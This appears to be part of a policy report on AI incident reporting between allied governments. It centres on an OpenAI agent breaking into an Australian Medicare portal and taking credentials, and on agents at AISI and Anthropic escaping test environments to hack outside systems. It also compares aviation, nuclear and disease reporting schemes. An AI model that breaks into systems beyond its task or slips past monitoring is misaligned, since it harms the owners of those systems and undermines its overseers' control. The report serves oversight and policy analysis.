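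If Britain had waited for American test results instead, the United States would have chosen which models to test and which findings to pass on, and Britain could not have checked a reassuring report. The joint tests of o1 had also shown that a second team was useful.

AISI's access also benefits American security. The government's apparent concern in June was a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and part of AISI's job is to find such weaknesses before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that AISI is well placed to be an "honest broker" because it does not belong to either AI superpower. AISI would find that role harder if it saw only the models Washington had cleared.

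The American reply is that a model that can find serious flaws in widely used software is dangerous as soon as anyone outside the developer has it. Until defenders have repaired the flaws, each extra tester adds another way for the model or its findings to leak. AISI's incident in July gave this argument some support, although there is no public sign that US officials cited it.

Delaying British testers' access to a model does little to protect it if the company's own security is weak. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told The Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models, as Butcher reports. If Irving is right, keeping a model from AISI also leaves Britain with less time to prepare for an attacker who has stolen it.

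Putting US systems first would also protect Britain to some extent. When an American company repairs a flaw in software that both countries use, British users can install the same update. Those updates don't protect software that only British hospitals or power companies use, which American testers have little reason to examine. The security argument therefore supports only a short American head start with a fixed end.

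## How does a government learn of an AI incident that began in an allied country?

A government usually finds out when the company whose model caused the incident notices it and decides to report it. In September 2026 Australia learned this way that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health-statistics service 83 days earlier. European and US AI laws would probably not have made OpenAI tell Australia any sooner, and they do not require the authorities that receive a report to pass it to an ally.

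### The Medicare portal

The agent was an internal OpenAI model without the safeguards of the company's public products. OpenAI had asked it how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. When the agent could not find the figures, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026). The agent reached non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records.

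Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament in November, to reconstruct what followed. The dates below are in Australian time, except for the last. Most other accounts date the breach to 18 June because it was still the 18th in the United States.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the previous step |
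|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 29 |
| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email | 1 |
| 15 September | Its staff confirm that the weakness is real | 4 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute know | 4 |
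| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public, in New York | 4 |

The prime minister's office heard of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI accounts for 83 of those days and the Australian government for nine. OpenAI had no record of the breach for the first 54 days, then had one for 29 days before it told Australia. (TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) says that OpenAI knew on 11 August, which would change these figures to 53 and 30.) The government's nine days are a tenth of the whole delay, but almost a quarter of the delay after OpenAI recorded the breach.

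OpenAI had emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public. The email arrived at 2.42 am on a Thursday, and nobody read it for 35 and a half hours. The agency says it checks that inbox daily, so it had probably missed a check or run late. Staff started testing the claim after the weekend, on Monday, and confirmed it on Tuesday, but the prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security coordinator were not told until the ninth day.

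Some of this checking was sensible, because a public inbox presumably attracts many false alarms, and ministers would soon stop reading alerts if they received every tip. The four days after Tuesday are harder to defend, because by then the agency knew that a leading AI developer had correctly reported that its own model had broken into a government system.

Albanese also blamed OpenAI for part of the government's delay. *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* (Hall, 2026) reports his complaint that the company used a generic public address instead of an official channel for cybersecurity reports. Albanese later raised the matter in person with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, so the company could presumably have found a more senior contact in Canberra if it had tried.

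### Why OpenAI waited

OpenAI explained that it wanted to give Australia a full account and needed time to investigate, but admitted that it "should have shared preliminary findings sooner" (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). The company apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026): "We are sorry and working to do better in the future." Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

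OpenAI was searching through billions of evaluation and training runs after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July. If its software wrongly flagged just one run in 100,000, people would have to read 10,000 false alarms for every billion runs. The size of the search helps explain why the company took until August to find the breach, but not why it then kept a documented case to itself for another month.

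Meanwhile, the weakness in the portal was presumably still there for others to find. If a criminal had a 1% chance of finding it each day, the chance over 29 days would be about 25%. Even if OpenAI had been only half sure that the breach was real, an early warning would have been worth a few days of an Australian analyst's time.

A quick report is more likely to contain mistakes. OpenAI's first email said its review had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials, but Stanciuc's account, written after the apology, says the model took login credentials. An ally that receives a first report therefore also needs the corrections, as does anyone it has passed the report to.

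TechSpot reports that on 24 September Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, said OpenAI's agents had accessed public information in the normal way at three other public bodies. Days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had used exposed credentials at two of them. The company had notified Services Australia and Victoria's health department on 10 September, a New South Wales crime-statistics bureau on 18 September, and a federal health-data institute on 24 September. It had not considered the last case serious enough to disclose.

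ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) describes a fifth case, in which a model gathered unpublished fire statistics from a New South Wales parks service, probably in June. OpenAI told state officials on 1 October. By then it had notified five public bodies, belonging to one federal and two state governments, on four different dates. Only OpenAI could see that the cases formed a pattern, because each body could see only its own.

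The public record does not show whether any US agency knew about the Medicare breach before Australia did. OpenAI had reasons to talk to the US government that summer. It had an agreement with CAISI on testing models, and Smalley and Greig report that its agents had also tried and failed to breach the US Department of Education's website. But neither OpenAI nor the US government has said whether the company mentioned Australia.

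### How AISI reported its own incident

AISI's failed hacking test in July also crossed a border, because a British institute was running American models that misbehaved on GitHub, an American platform, between 25 and 28 July. According to AISI, its staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the first alert. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre and other authorities later the same day. AISI went public on 4 August, according to Cyber Daily.

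| | OpenAI and the Medicare portal | AISI's hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| From misconduct to discovery | 54 days | Up to 3 days |
| First government body told | Services Australia, 29 days after discovery | National Cyber Security Centre, on the day of discovery |
| Channel | Public security inbox | Direct briefing |
| From discovery to public announcement | 42 days, by Australia's prime minister | 7 days, by AISI |

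AISI did much better, but it had an easier job because it had 122 runs to search, not billions, and the first authority it had to tell was part of the same government. It was also lucky that the agent used Tor, because AISI had no system watching the test itself and its general security monitoring detected the agent only through that traffic. An agent that hid its traffic less conspicuously might have gone on for longer. AISI has since been auditing older tests for similar behaviour that nobody noticed. It paused its riskiest hacking tests, and by 1 October it had added live monitoring and tighter internet controls and could resume most of its work.

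AISI did less well at informing foreign governments. It warned GitHub before publishing but has not said that it warned the US government, which may have learned about the incident from GitHub, Britain's cyber agency or AISI's website.

### What the law requires

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want to report incidents promptly. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said his company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government sites and would have told the government of any "within a matter of days or sooner".

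Anthropic's record does not fully support this. Three days after Orr spoke, it disclosed incidents of its own on government websites. In one, Claude sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Orr may have meant that Anthropic reports incidents within days of finding them, but that is little help to a government if Anthropic takes months to find them.

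Several laws and official demands now set rules on reporting:

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline | May or must the recipient tell a foreign government? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" | May, if the foreign regulator has agreed to keep the information confidential |
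| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Companies that signed it, to the same authorities | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | Same as the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Not mentioned; may tell the US federal government |
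| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers, to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Similar to California's | 72 hours | No duty to |
| US task force's demand of 9 October 2026 | AI developers, to the federal government | Security incidents with their models | Reportedly immediate | Not public |

None of these rules requires the recipient to tell a foreign government. The EU's comes closest, because it expressly allows the Commission to share confidential information with a foreign regulator.

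The Medicare breach would probably not have triggered the state laws anyway. California's definition covers death or injury resulting from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that breaks into a foreign government's computer and reads files fits none of these descriptions, unless investigators find that it also deceived OpenAI in that way.

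The EU's code looks more promising, since OpenAI has signed it and it lists cyberattacks among the breaches to report within five days. If that deadline had applied, a report would have been due by 17 August, 24 days before OpenAI wrote to Australia, but it would have gone to Brussels rather than Australia. The AI Act also exempts research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market. The model that entered the Medicare portal was internal, so OpenAI could argue that the Act's reporting duty did not cover it.

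The Commission may soon test that argument. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. A finding against them would make it much harder to leave internal incidents out of future reports. But the evidence the investigations produce about past incidents will arrive long after a warning would have been useful.

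#### The American demand

The US demand seems to cover more kinds of incident than the state laws, but much less about it is public. The Straits Times reports in one sentence that President Trump's new AI task force told developers on 9 October that they must report security incidents with their models. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) says the task force was responding to Anthropic's disclosures. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), a summary of other outlets' reporting, says the demand applies to every AI company, companies must report and fix incidents immediately, and the administration has not specified any penalties.

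The task force issued this demand before it had finished setting itself up. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported about a week later that the task force had formally adopted its charter. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) points out that the task force does not include CISA, the agency American organisations normally turn to after a cyberattack. This could matter to allies, whose own cyber agencies are used to dealing with CISA. If a developer tells the task force about a breach in Canada, someone on the task force has to think to tell the Canadian government and know whom to call.

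The demand could still be the most useful of these rules for allies, because most frontier developers are American. If they comply, Washington will learn of incidents anywhere in the world that no ally could have detected itself. Washington could then choose whether to share those reports with allies, as the dispute over British access to models showed it already can with test results.

#### Australia's plans

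Information Age reports that the Medicare breach has strengthened the Australian government's case for an AI safety law in 2027, and that ministers have set up a taskforce and a rapid review by government agencies. OpenAI is separately setting up a group of Australian experts from outside the company, who are due to propose better reporting rules before the end of 2026. Their advice could be valuable, but OpenAI handled the breach badly and is creating the group itself, so the government will need to check that the proposed rules would have caught the breach in time.

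An Australian law could require developers to report any incident that involves an Australian system directly to the Australian government, and could specify which office to contact. The law would be hard to enforce against a company with few staff or assets in the country, though OpenAI and Anthropic both want to expand there. It also would not require developers to report an agent that had so far attacked only Canadian systems, even if the same model was about to attack systems in Sydney.

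### The OECD's framework and monitor

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, has done the most to standardise how governments describe AI incidents. *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (OECD, 2025) sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident. They include what happened and when, how severe it was, what kind of harm it caused and to whom, the industry involved, and details of the AI system and its task. Some criteria are mandatory, but most are optional, and governments can adapt the framework to their own laws.

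A shared form would have helped in September. OpenAI's email to Services Australia described what the model had done on the server and offered supporting evidence. An AI institute would also have wanted to know which model it was, which safeguards were off, what task it had been given, and whether OpenAI had found similar behaviour elsewhere. With fields for those facts, Australia could have compared its case with AISI's and noticed that both involved agents pursuing a task in ways their operators had not intended.

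The framework is only a form. It sets no deadline, names no recipient and does not require anyone to fill it in. The OECD also distinguishes an incident, which causes harm, from a hazard, which could plausibly lead to harm. Two governments could reasonably disagree about whether it is an incident or a hazard when an AI agent reads confidential statistics but harms nobody.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is a database that identifies incidents from news articles, without requiring governments to report them. Its software scans a large number of articles each day, groups those about the same event, and classifies the event by features such as the type of harm. The monitor is useful for seeing which problems the press is covering and how coverage changes. However, the number of incidents it records depends on journalists' interest, so a rise could mean that AI systems are causing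 more harm or that editors are more interested in such stories.

The monitor cannot include an incident until a journalist writes about it. When an agent misbehaves during internal training, the evidence is in the developer's logs, and perhaps in the logs of a victim who has not noticed. The Medicare breach became public 97 days after it happened. A government relying on press-based data that summer would have seen nothing unusual in Australia.

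Press reports can also leave out the country where an incident happened. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found that three of its models had breached three organisations, with the earliest incidents dating back to April. Anthropic did not name the organisations, so a database built from press reports could count the breaches but could not sort them by country, and an allied government could not tell whether it had reason to ask questions.

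### Where the chain breaks

Slow detection caused more of the delay in the Medicare case than anything else. Every legal deadline described above depends on the developer first knowing about the incident, so even perfect compliance would not have shortened the 54 days. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have spotted the activity and alerted staff for urgent review, and that its research models now get stored copies of web pages instead of live internet access. If these measures work, they will help Australia more than any reporting deadline. Outsiders cannot easily check whether they do, so governments have reason to ask for evidence about the monitoring as well as reports of what it finds.

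The company's decision to wait caused the next largest delay, and the easiest one for a law to fix. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline, if it had applied to an incident like this one, would have brought the warning forward from 10 September to 15 August. The law would need to cover unauthorised access that causes no physical harm, and require developers to report what they know and correct it later. It would also lead to more mistaken reports. Services Australia took five days to confirm a real breach after a month's investigation had gone into the report, and would probably have taken longer with a rough first account.

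The first recipient caused the least delay, and monitoring the mailbox at night would have saved at most a day and a half. A rule sending a developer's report about its own model straight to the national cyber agency, with a copy to the AI Safety Institute, might have saved most of the nine days. Governments already name national contact points for nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks, and could do the same for AI incidents at little expense.

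Onward transfer from one government to another is the least visible step. Australia did not need it, because OpenAI wrote directly to the agency it had wronged. Other allies did, since the same models might have been searching their servers for answers too. The Australian Signals Directorate, which helped with the forensic investigation, belongs to the Five Eyes and could have warned its partners through a secure channel. Whether it did so before Albanese's press conference is not public. The Network could hardly have been quicker, because Australia's AI Safety Institute had itself been waiting for nine days.

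The US and China have discussed a system for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents, according to TechSpot, although how it would work is unclear. It would be odd if the two rivals had a more dependable channel than the one between OpenAI and a US ally.

Each added step makes a warning less likely to arrive. Suppose that a developer has a 70% chance of detecting an incident quickly and, if it does, a 70% chance of reporting it promptly. Suppose also that the first recipient has a 90% chance of handling the report well, and that a home government has a 50% chance of passing it on in time. The affected ally then has a 22% chance of a timely warning. A law that made every developer report promptly to its home government would raise that chance to about 32%. If the law made developers report directly to the affected government instead, the chance would rise to 63%, because no other government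 would have to decide to share the report.

A duty to report directly to the affected government works only when the developer knows whose system its agent entered. OpenAI could recognise an Australian government website. But if an agent enters a rented server, there may be no clear sign of who uses the server or where they are, and a company with three weeks of logs to read may not find out quickly. The developer would have to report such incidents to its home government first, and an ally would learn of them only if that government tried to find out whose system it was or shared enough detail for others to search their own systems.

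## Which reporting systems have persuaded states to disclose their own failures?

No reporting system has reliably persuaded states to disclose their own failures. Aviation authorities have persuaded huge numbers of pilots and air traffic controllers to report their own mistakes by keeping their names secret and usually waiving penalties. But several governments admitted a nuclear accident or a disease outbreak only after outsiders had noticed it, and South Africa suffered for promptly reporting a new variant of COVID-19.

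In aviation, the UN agency ICAO sets the rules for investigating accidents through Annex 13 to its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention. The United States also runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which anyone in aviation can use. In nuclear power, a 1986 convention requires states to warn each other of accidents. Regulators exchange less urgent lessons through the International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS), run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. Plant operators inspect each other through the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). For disease, states report to the World Health Organization (WHO) under the International Health Regulations of 2005.

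| Scheme | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who sees it | What protects the reporter | What happens to those who stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex 13 | An accident or serious incident | Preliminary report in 30 days; final report in 12 months if possible | The states involved, then the public | Investigators look for causes, not blame | No penalty from ICAO |
| ASRS | Anything the reporter considers unsafe | 10 days, to qualify for the waiver | NASA; the public sees selected reports without names | Confidentiality, and usually no fine or suspension | Normal penalties if the regulator finds out |
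| 1986 nuclear convention | A release that could cross a border and matter to another state's safety | "Forthwith" | The IAEA and states that may be affected | States can mark some details confidential | No fixed penalty |
| IRS | An event with lessons for other plants | None that is binding | Mainly regulators and operators in member countries | Restricted access | Nothing formal |
| WANO | A scheduled review, about every four years, or a significant event | Set by WANO | Other operators; the reviewed operator gets the full review | Confidentiality | Pressure from other operators |
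| International Health Regulations | One of four listed diseases, or an event that meets two of four tests | 24 hours after the state has assessed it | WHO, which may tell other states | Limits on trade and travel barriers, which nobody enforces | No fine, but WHO can act on unofficial sources |

### Accidents that are hard to hide

States almost always admit that an airliner has crashed, because a crash is difficult to conceal, but they are much worse at explaining it. ICAO (2025) lists the deadlines in the table and adds that a state that misses the 12-month target should publish a statement on each anniversary of the accident. *Annex 13 at a Glance*, from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, reports that only 63% of the 203 accidents between 2019 and 2023 had completed reports, which leaves about 75 without one.

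According to IATA, the airlines' trade body, some states fail to publish final accident reports promptly partly because accidents have become rare. There was one for every 268,703 flights in 2005 and one for every 760,000 in 2025, so many states seem to have lost the ability to investigate them. Embarrassment probably matters too, because a final report may criticise the state's own airline, regulator or air traffic controllers. IATA's *Annual Safety Report* argues that prompt publication puts safety ahead of "political, legal, or reputational considerations".

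### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In October 1974 the crew of an American airliner approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn those at other airlines. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to this crash.

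The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots did not trust an agency that could suspend their licences. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) reports that pilots believed the FAA had manipulated or left out data they gave it for an earlier study. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to take over the programme in 1976.

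FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how a report travels:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA an account of what went wrong.
2. NASA checks it for crimes and accidents, which it refers to the authorities with the names attached.
3. For every other report, NASA removes anything that could identify the people involved and returns the slip with the reporter's name, which serves as a receipt.
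4. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record it. But it will not impose a fine or suspension if the reporter filed within 10 days, the violation was accidental and involved no crime, accident or sign of incompetence, and the reporter had no other violation in the previous five years.

According to the FAA, NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

ASRS received 1,464 reports in its first quarter. It now usually gets more than 10,000 a month, and its total has passed 2.3 million. Some of that growth comes from increased air traffic and from airlines forwarding reports from their own schemes. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* shows that reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

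Changes to the rules are better evidence of what makes people report:

| Change | What happened to reports |
|---|---|
| The FAA ends immunity for people who report near-collisions, by the early 1970s | They fall so far that the FAA abandons the scheme |
| NASA takes over from the FAA, 1976 | They rise about tenfold |
| The FAA limits the waiver to the person who files the report, 1979 | No lasting fall; from over 5,000 a year before the change to 106,087 in 2023 |
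| Denmark's regulator has to reveal the contents of reports, 1997 | The 1998 total is half that of 1996 |
| Dutch prosecutors charge three controllers over a 1998 near miss | Controllers' reports fall by half |
| Denmark makes reporting compulsory, confidential and free of punishment, 2001 | Reports of problems in flight rise by more than 75% |

The strongest evidence for confidentiality comes from Denmark in 1997, where a freedom of information law forced the regulator to disclose the reports (Christensen 2007, *Learning from Incidents*). Airlines complained, and even the state's accident investigators stopped giving the regulator extra information. The Dutch case shows that fear of prosecution can be enough to silence people. Moxon reports that the court found the controllers "not to be devoid of blame" but did not punish them, and the head of the Dutch air traffic service said the service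 was still suffering the effects.

NASA's takeover suggests that who receives the reports also matters. The FAA had already offered in 1975 to waive penalties, so immunity alone cannot explain the tenfold rise. Pilots' and controllers' organisations also negotiated changes to the new system and then recommended it to their members.

The effect of the 2001 Danish law is harder to interpret because the law changed several rules at once. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) describes how it became illegal both to withhold a report and to disclose one. Either the duty to report or the protection for those who reported could have produced the increase in reports.

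Immunity also makes rules harder to enforce. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish it, arguing that it had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, compared with 324 that the agency had completed. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have broken a rule. A congressman replied that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed only because the FAA had not asked NASA in time whether a report existed. The compromise kept immunity for people who reported themselves but ended it for everyone else involved.

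ICAO has since spread the principle through Annex 19 to the Chicago Convention, which covers safety management. Under the annex, states should set up voluntary reporting systems and generally keep the information out of disciplinary proceedings, except in cases such as gross negligence.

### Do the reports lead to fixes?

Some reports clearly lead to changes. Eisenbraun describes a case in which controllers told a pilot approaching Las Vegas at night to descend to 3,500 feet. The pilot asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning that it was 4,800 feet. NASA already had a similar report from another pilot. It told the FAA, which changed its procedures.

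ASRS cannot order anyone to fix a problem, so it alerts those who can fix it, such as an airport or a manufacturer. In the first quarter, ASRS sent 130 alerts and got 108 replies, with action under way on 70, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. Replies later became less frequent. From 1999 to 2006, between 24% and 36% of its alerts and less urgent notices drew a reply each year, according to ASRS figures. Some recipients may have fixed problems without replying, so the share of problems fixed could be higher.

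Most reports never lead to an alert. NASA's figures for 2014 to 2023 show 928,282 reports and 1,556 alerts, or about one for every 600 reports. The other reports can still reveal trends, but finding them takes staff. When InvestigateWest looked into the system, only 20% of reports were being fully processed, and the budget had been flat since 1997. Allies that collected AI incident reports would need to pay people to read them.

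Denmark offers some evidence that incident reporting can make flying safer. Reports there revealed many cases of private pilots straying onto runways, and the regulator ran a campaign against this in autumn 2002. Recorded cases rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 by 2006. The early rise may only mean that the campaign taught people to report. The later fall is better evidence of improvement, because the scheme still received about 3,700 reports of all kinds a year. But most of the cases came from one airport with a complicated layout, so the improvement may not have extended much further.

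### When the reporter is a government or a company

A regulator that publishes its own safety record has more to lose than a pilot who reports to somebody else. After the government fired three-quarters of the FAA's air traffic controllers for striking in 1981, the agency repeatedly cited a falling number of near-collisions as evidence that flying was still safe. *Aviation Safety* (Moore, 1987) describes how a consumer group used freedom of information law to get the original reports from three of the FAA's nine regions. Many of these reports had never entered the FAA's database. Near-collisions had been rising all along, and the agency then raised its count for 1983 from 286 to 475 and for 1984 from 299 to 589.

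Bad procedures explain at least some of the error in the FAA's published count, because the agency logged a report only after investigating it and some reports never reached headquarters. But an ally relying on that count would have been just as misled as if the agency had lied. The consumer group found the error because it could compare the total with the reports behind it.

The FAA also has a scheme for companies, which is a closer parallel to an AI developer reporting on its own model. An airline can avoid a fine by disclosing a violation before the FAA finds it, stopping it at once and agreeing on a lasting fix (FAA, *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program*, 2006).

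This scheme failed badly in 2007. Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had flown 46 jets without required inspections for cracks, and an FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure even though the airline was still flying them. Two FAA inspectors exposed the arrangement, and Southwest later agreed to pay $7.5 million. A waiver for companies therefore needs someone to check that the dangerous activity has stopped. With AI, they would check that the developer had withdrawn or contained the model.

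### Nuclear power

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union said nothing to other countries until the evening of 28 April, almost 68 hours later. By then, the fallout had set off alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away.

States adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) five months later. It covers reactors, fuel and waste facilities, transport and the radioactive power sources of spacecraft. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's summary, states must report accidents that could release radioactive material across a border and be "of radiological safety significance for another state". The convention sets no numerical threshold for significance, so the state that had the accident is the first to judge whether it qualifies.

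In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, but no country reported an accident. In 2019 a large group of scientists led by Olivier Masson traced the most likely source to the southern Urals, the site of Russia's Mayak nuclear complex. Russia denied responsibility. Even if the material was its own, Russia could have argued that the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident did not apply, because the levels over the rest of Europe were too low to endanger health.

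The IRS covers smaller events and aims to help regulators learn from each other. It receives roughly 80 reports a year, or about one for every five of the world's more than 400 reactors, though the number should be far lower than aviation's because the IRS accepts only events with wider lessons and reports are supposed to include a detailed analysis.

Some events never reach an international reporting system because the operator hides them from its own government. In June 1999, control rods slipped out of place during maintenance at Japan's Shika plant and started an uncontrolled chain reaction that lasted about 15 minutes. The operator, Hokuriku Electric, concealed this until 2007. After it confessed, Tokyo Electric admitted that a similar event at one of its Fukushima reactors in 1978 had lasted more than seven hours. If other operators had known about the 1978 event, they might have prevented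 the one at Shika. No agreement between governments could have helped, because the Japanese government did not know about the 1978 event.

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) tries to reach operators directly. Operators founded it in 1989, and every company that runs a commercial nuclear power plant is now a member. A team of engineers from other companies spends a few weeks at a plant, then gives the plant's managers a frank, confidential report. The managers know that their peers will return, and that an accident anywhere damages the whole industry.

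Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell by more than half worldwide between 1990 and the mid-2000s. WANO may have contributed, but so did better equipment, stricter regulators and more experienced staff. Because WANO's reviews are confidential, outsiders also cannot check whether operators fix the problems reviewers find. Tokyo Electric kept hiding the 1978 event for years after joining WANO.

### Disease outbreaks

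Until 2007, international health rules required states to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and WHO depended largely on what governments chose to tell it. SARS made this weakness obvious. The first known patient fell ill in southern China in November 2002, but China did not report the outbreak to WHO until February 2003, after rumours had reached the organisation.

The 2005 International Health Regulations, which took effect in June 2007, cover any event that could become an international emergency. A state must assess whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to limits on trade or travel. If at least two of these are true, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of finishing its assessment, which can take up to 48 hours. WHO can also use unofficial sources, such as news reports and doctors' messages, and ask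 the government to confirm them. If the government does not cooperate, WHO may tell other states what it knows.

The world has become faster at noticing outbreaks. *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (Emily Chan and colleagues, 2010) examined outbreaks that WHO had verified between 1996 and 2009. The median time from the start of an outbreak to its discovery fell from 29.5 days to 13.5, and the time to the first public report fell from 40 days to 19. The new rules can explain at most part of this, because they applied for just the last two and a half years of the study period and the internet was spreading news of outbreaks faster throughout. Studies of this kind also miss any outbreak that a government successfully hides.

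At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, unofficial sources let WHO question China without waiting for it to come forward, but WHO could not make China answer on time or in full. WHO learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan from public reports on 31 December 2019 and asked China about them the next day. China replied on 3 January, although the International Health Regulations call for a first answer within 24 hours.

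#### What honesty cost South Africa

South Africa followed the regulations when it told WHO on 24 November 2021 about a new coronavirus variant, soon named Omicron. Within two days Britain, the European Union and the United States had announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa. The South African government protested that "excellent science should be applauded and not punished". Dutch scientists later found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so it had reached Europe before South Africa reported it. Britain lifted its restrictions after about three weeks and the United States after about five.

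The International Health Regulations say that barriers imposed during outbreaks should rest on scientific evidence and restrict travel no more than necessary, but nobody can enforce this. The political scientist Catherine Worsnop, who has also studied how barriers affect the speed of reporting, found that during the 2009 flu pandemic governments with weak health systems were more likely to impose barriers that WHO had not recommended. These governments had few other visible ways to protect their citizens. If that is right, helping them prepare for outbreaks might protect states that report outbreaks honestly better than another promise not to close borders.

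#### Indonesia's bargain

Indonesia, which had one of the world's worst outbreaks of H5N1 bird flu in humans, could provide virus samples as well as a warning. It had been sending samples to WHO's laboratories, which passed them to vaccine makers. The government stopped sending them after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesia might not be able to afford. It announced its position in early 2007.

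The dispute led to the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which WHO's members adopted in 2011. Countries share samples of flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. In return, companies that use WHO's flu network pay half its running costs, about $28 million a year when the framework began. Vaccine makers can also promise WHO at least 10% of the vaccine they produce during a pandemic, donating some and selling the rest at an affordable price.

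The bargain gave countries a reason to share that did not depend on goodwill. It has raised money for laboratories and led to contracts with major manufacturers. But there has been no flu pandemic since 2009, so nobody knows whether the companies would deliver the vaccine while their own governments were demanding it. The framework also covers only one kind of virus. When WHO's members adopted a broader pandemic agreement in 2025, they could not agree on the details of a similar exchange and left them to a separate annex.

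### Which features would work for AI?

A simple calculation shows how these features fit together. Suppose an AI incident would cost a developer r if it reported the incident itself and d if somebody else exposed it, and that the chance of exposure is q. A developer that cares only about these costs will report when

r < q × d

If a developer loses 2 (r) by reporting a failure and 10 (d) if it is caught hiding one, it reports when the chance of exposure is above 20%. Waiving fines for developers that report might lower r to 1, which lowers the threshold to 10%. If allies react to reports by banning the developer's products, and r rises to 6, the threshold rises to 60%. Immunity and outside detection can therefore partly replace each other, but punishing developers that report honestly undoes the effect of both.

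An incident inside a laboratory may have only a 5% chance of exposure. In this example, r would have to fall below 0.5 before the developer reported it. A waiver might not lower r that far, because investors and customers can impose larger losses than regulators do, and regulators cannot waive those losses.

The evidence is strongest for confidentiality, but it would protect an AI company less than it protects a pilot. A pilot's report is one of thousands filed that month, while so few companies make frontier models that a reader could often guess which one had filed. Before supporting the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), aviation organisations insisted on removing airlines' names and aircraft models from its database. If AI reports left out the model's name in the same way, an ally that received one would not know which system to switch off.

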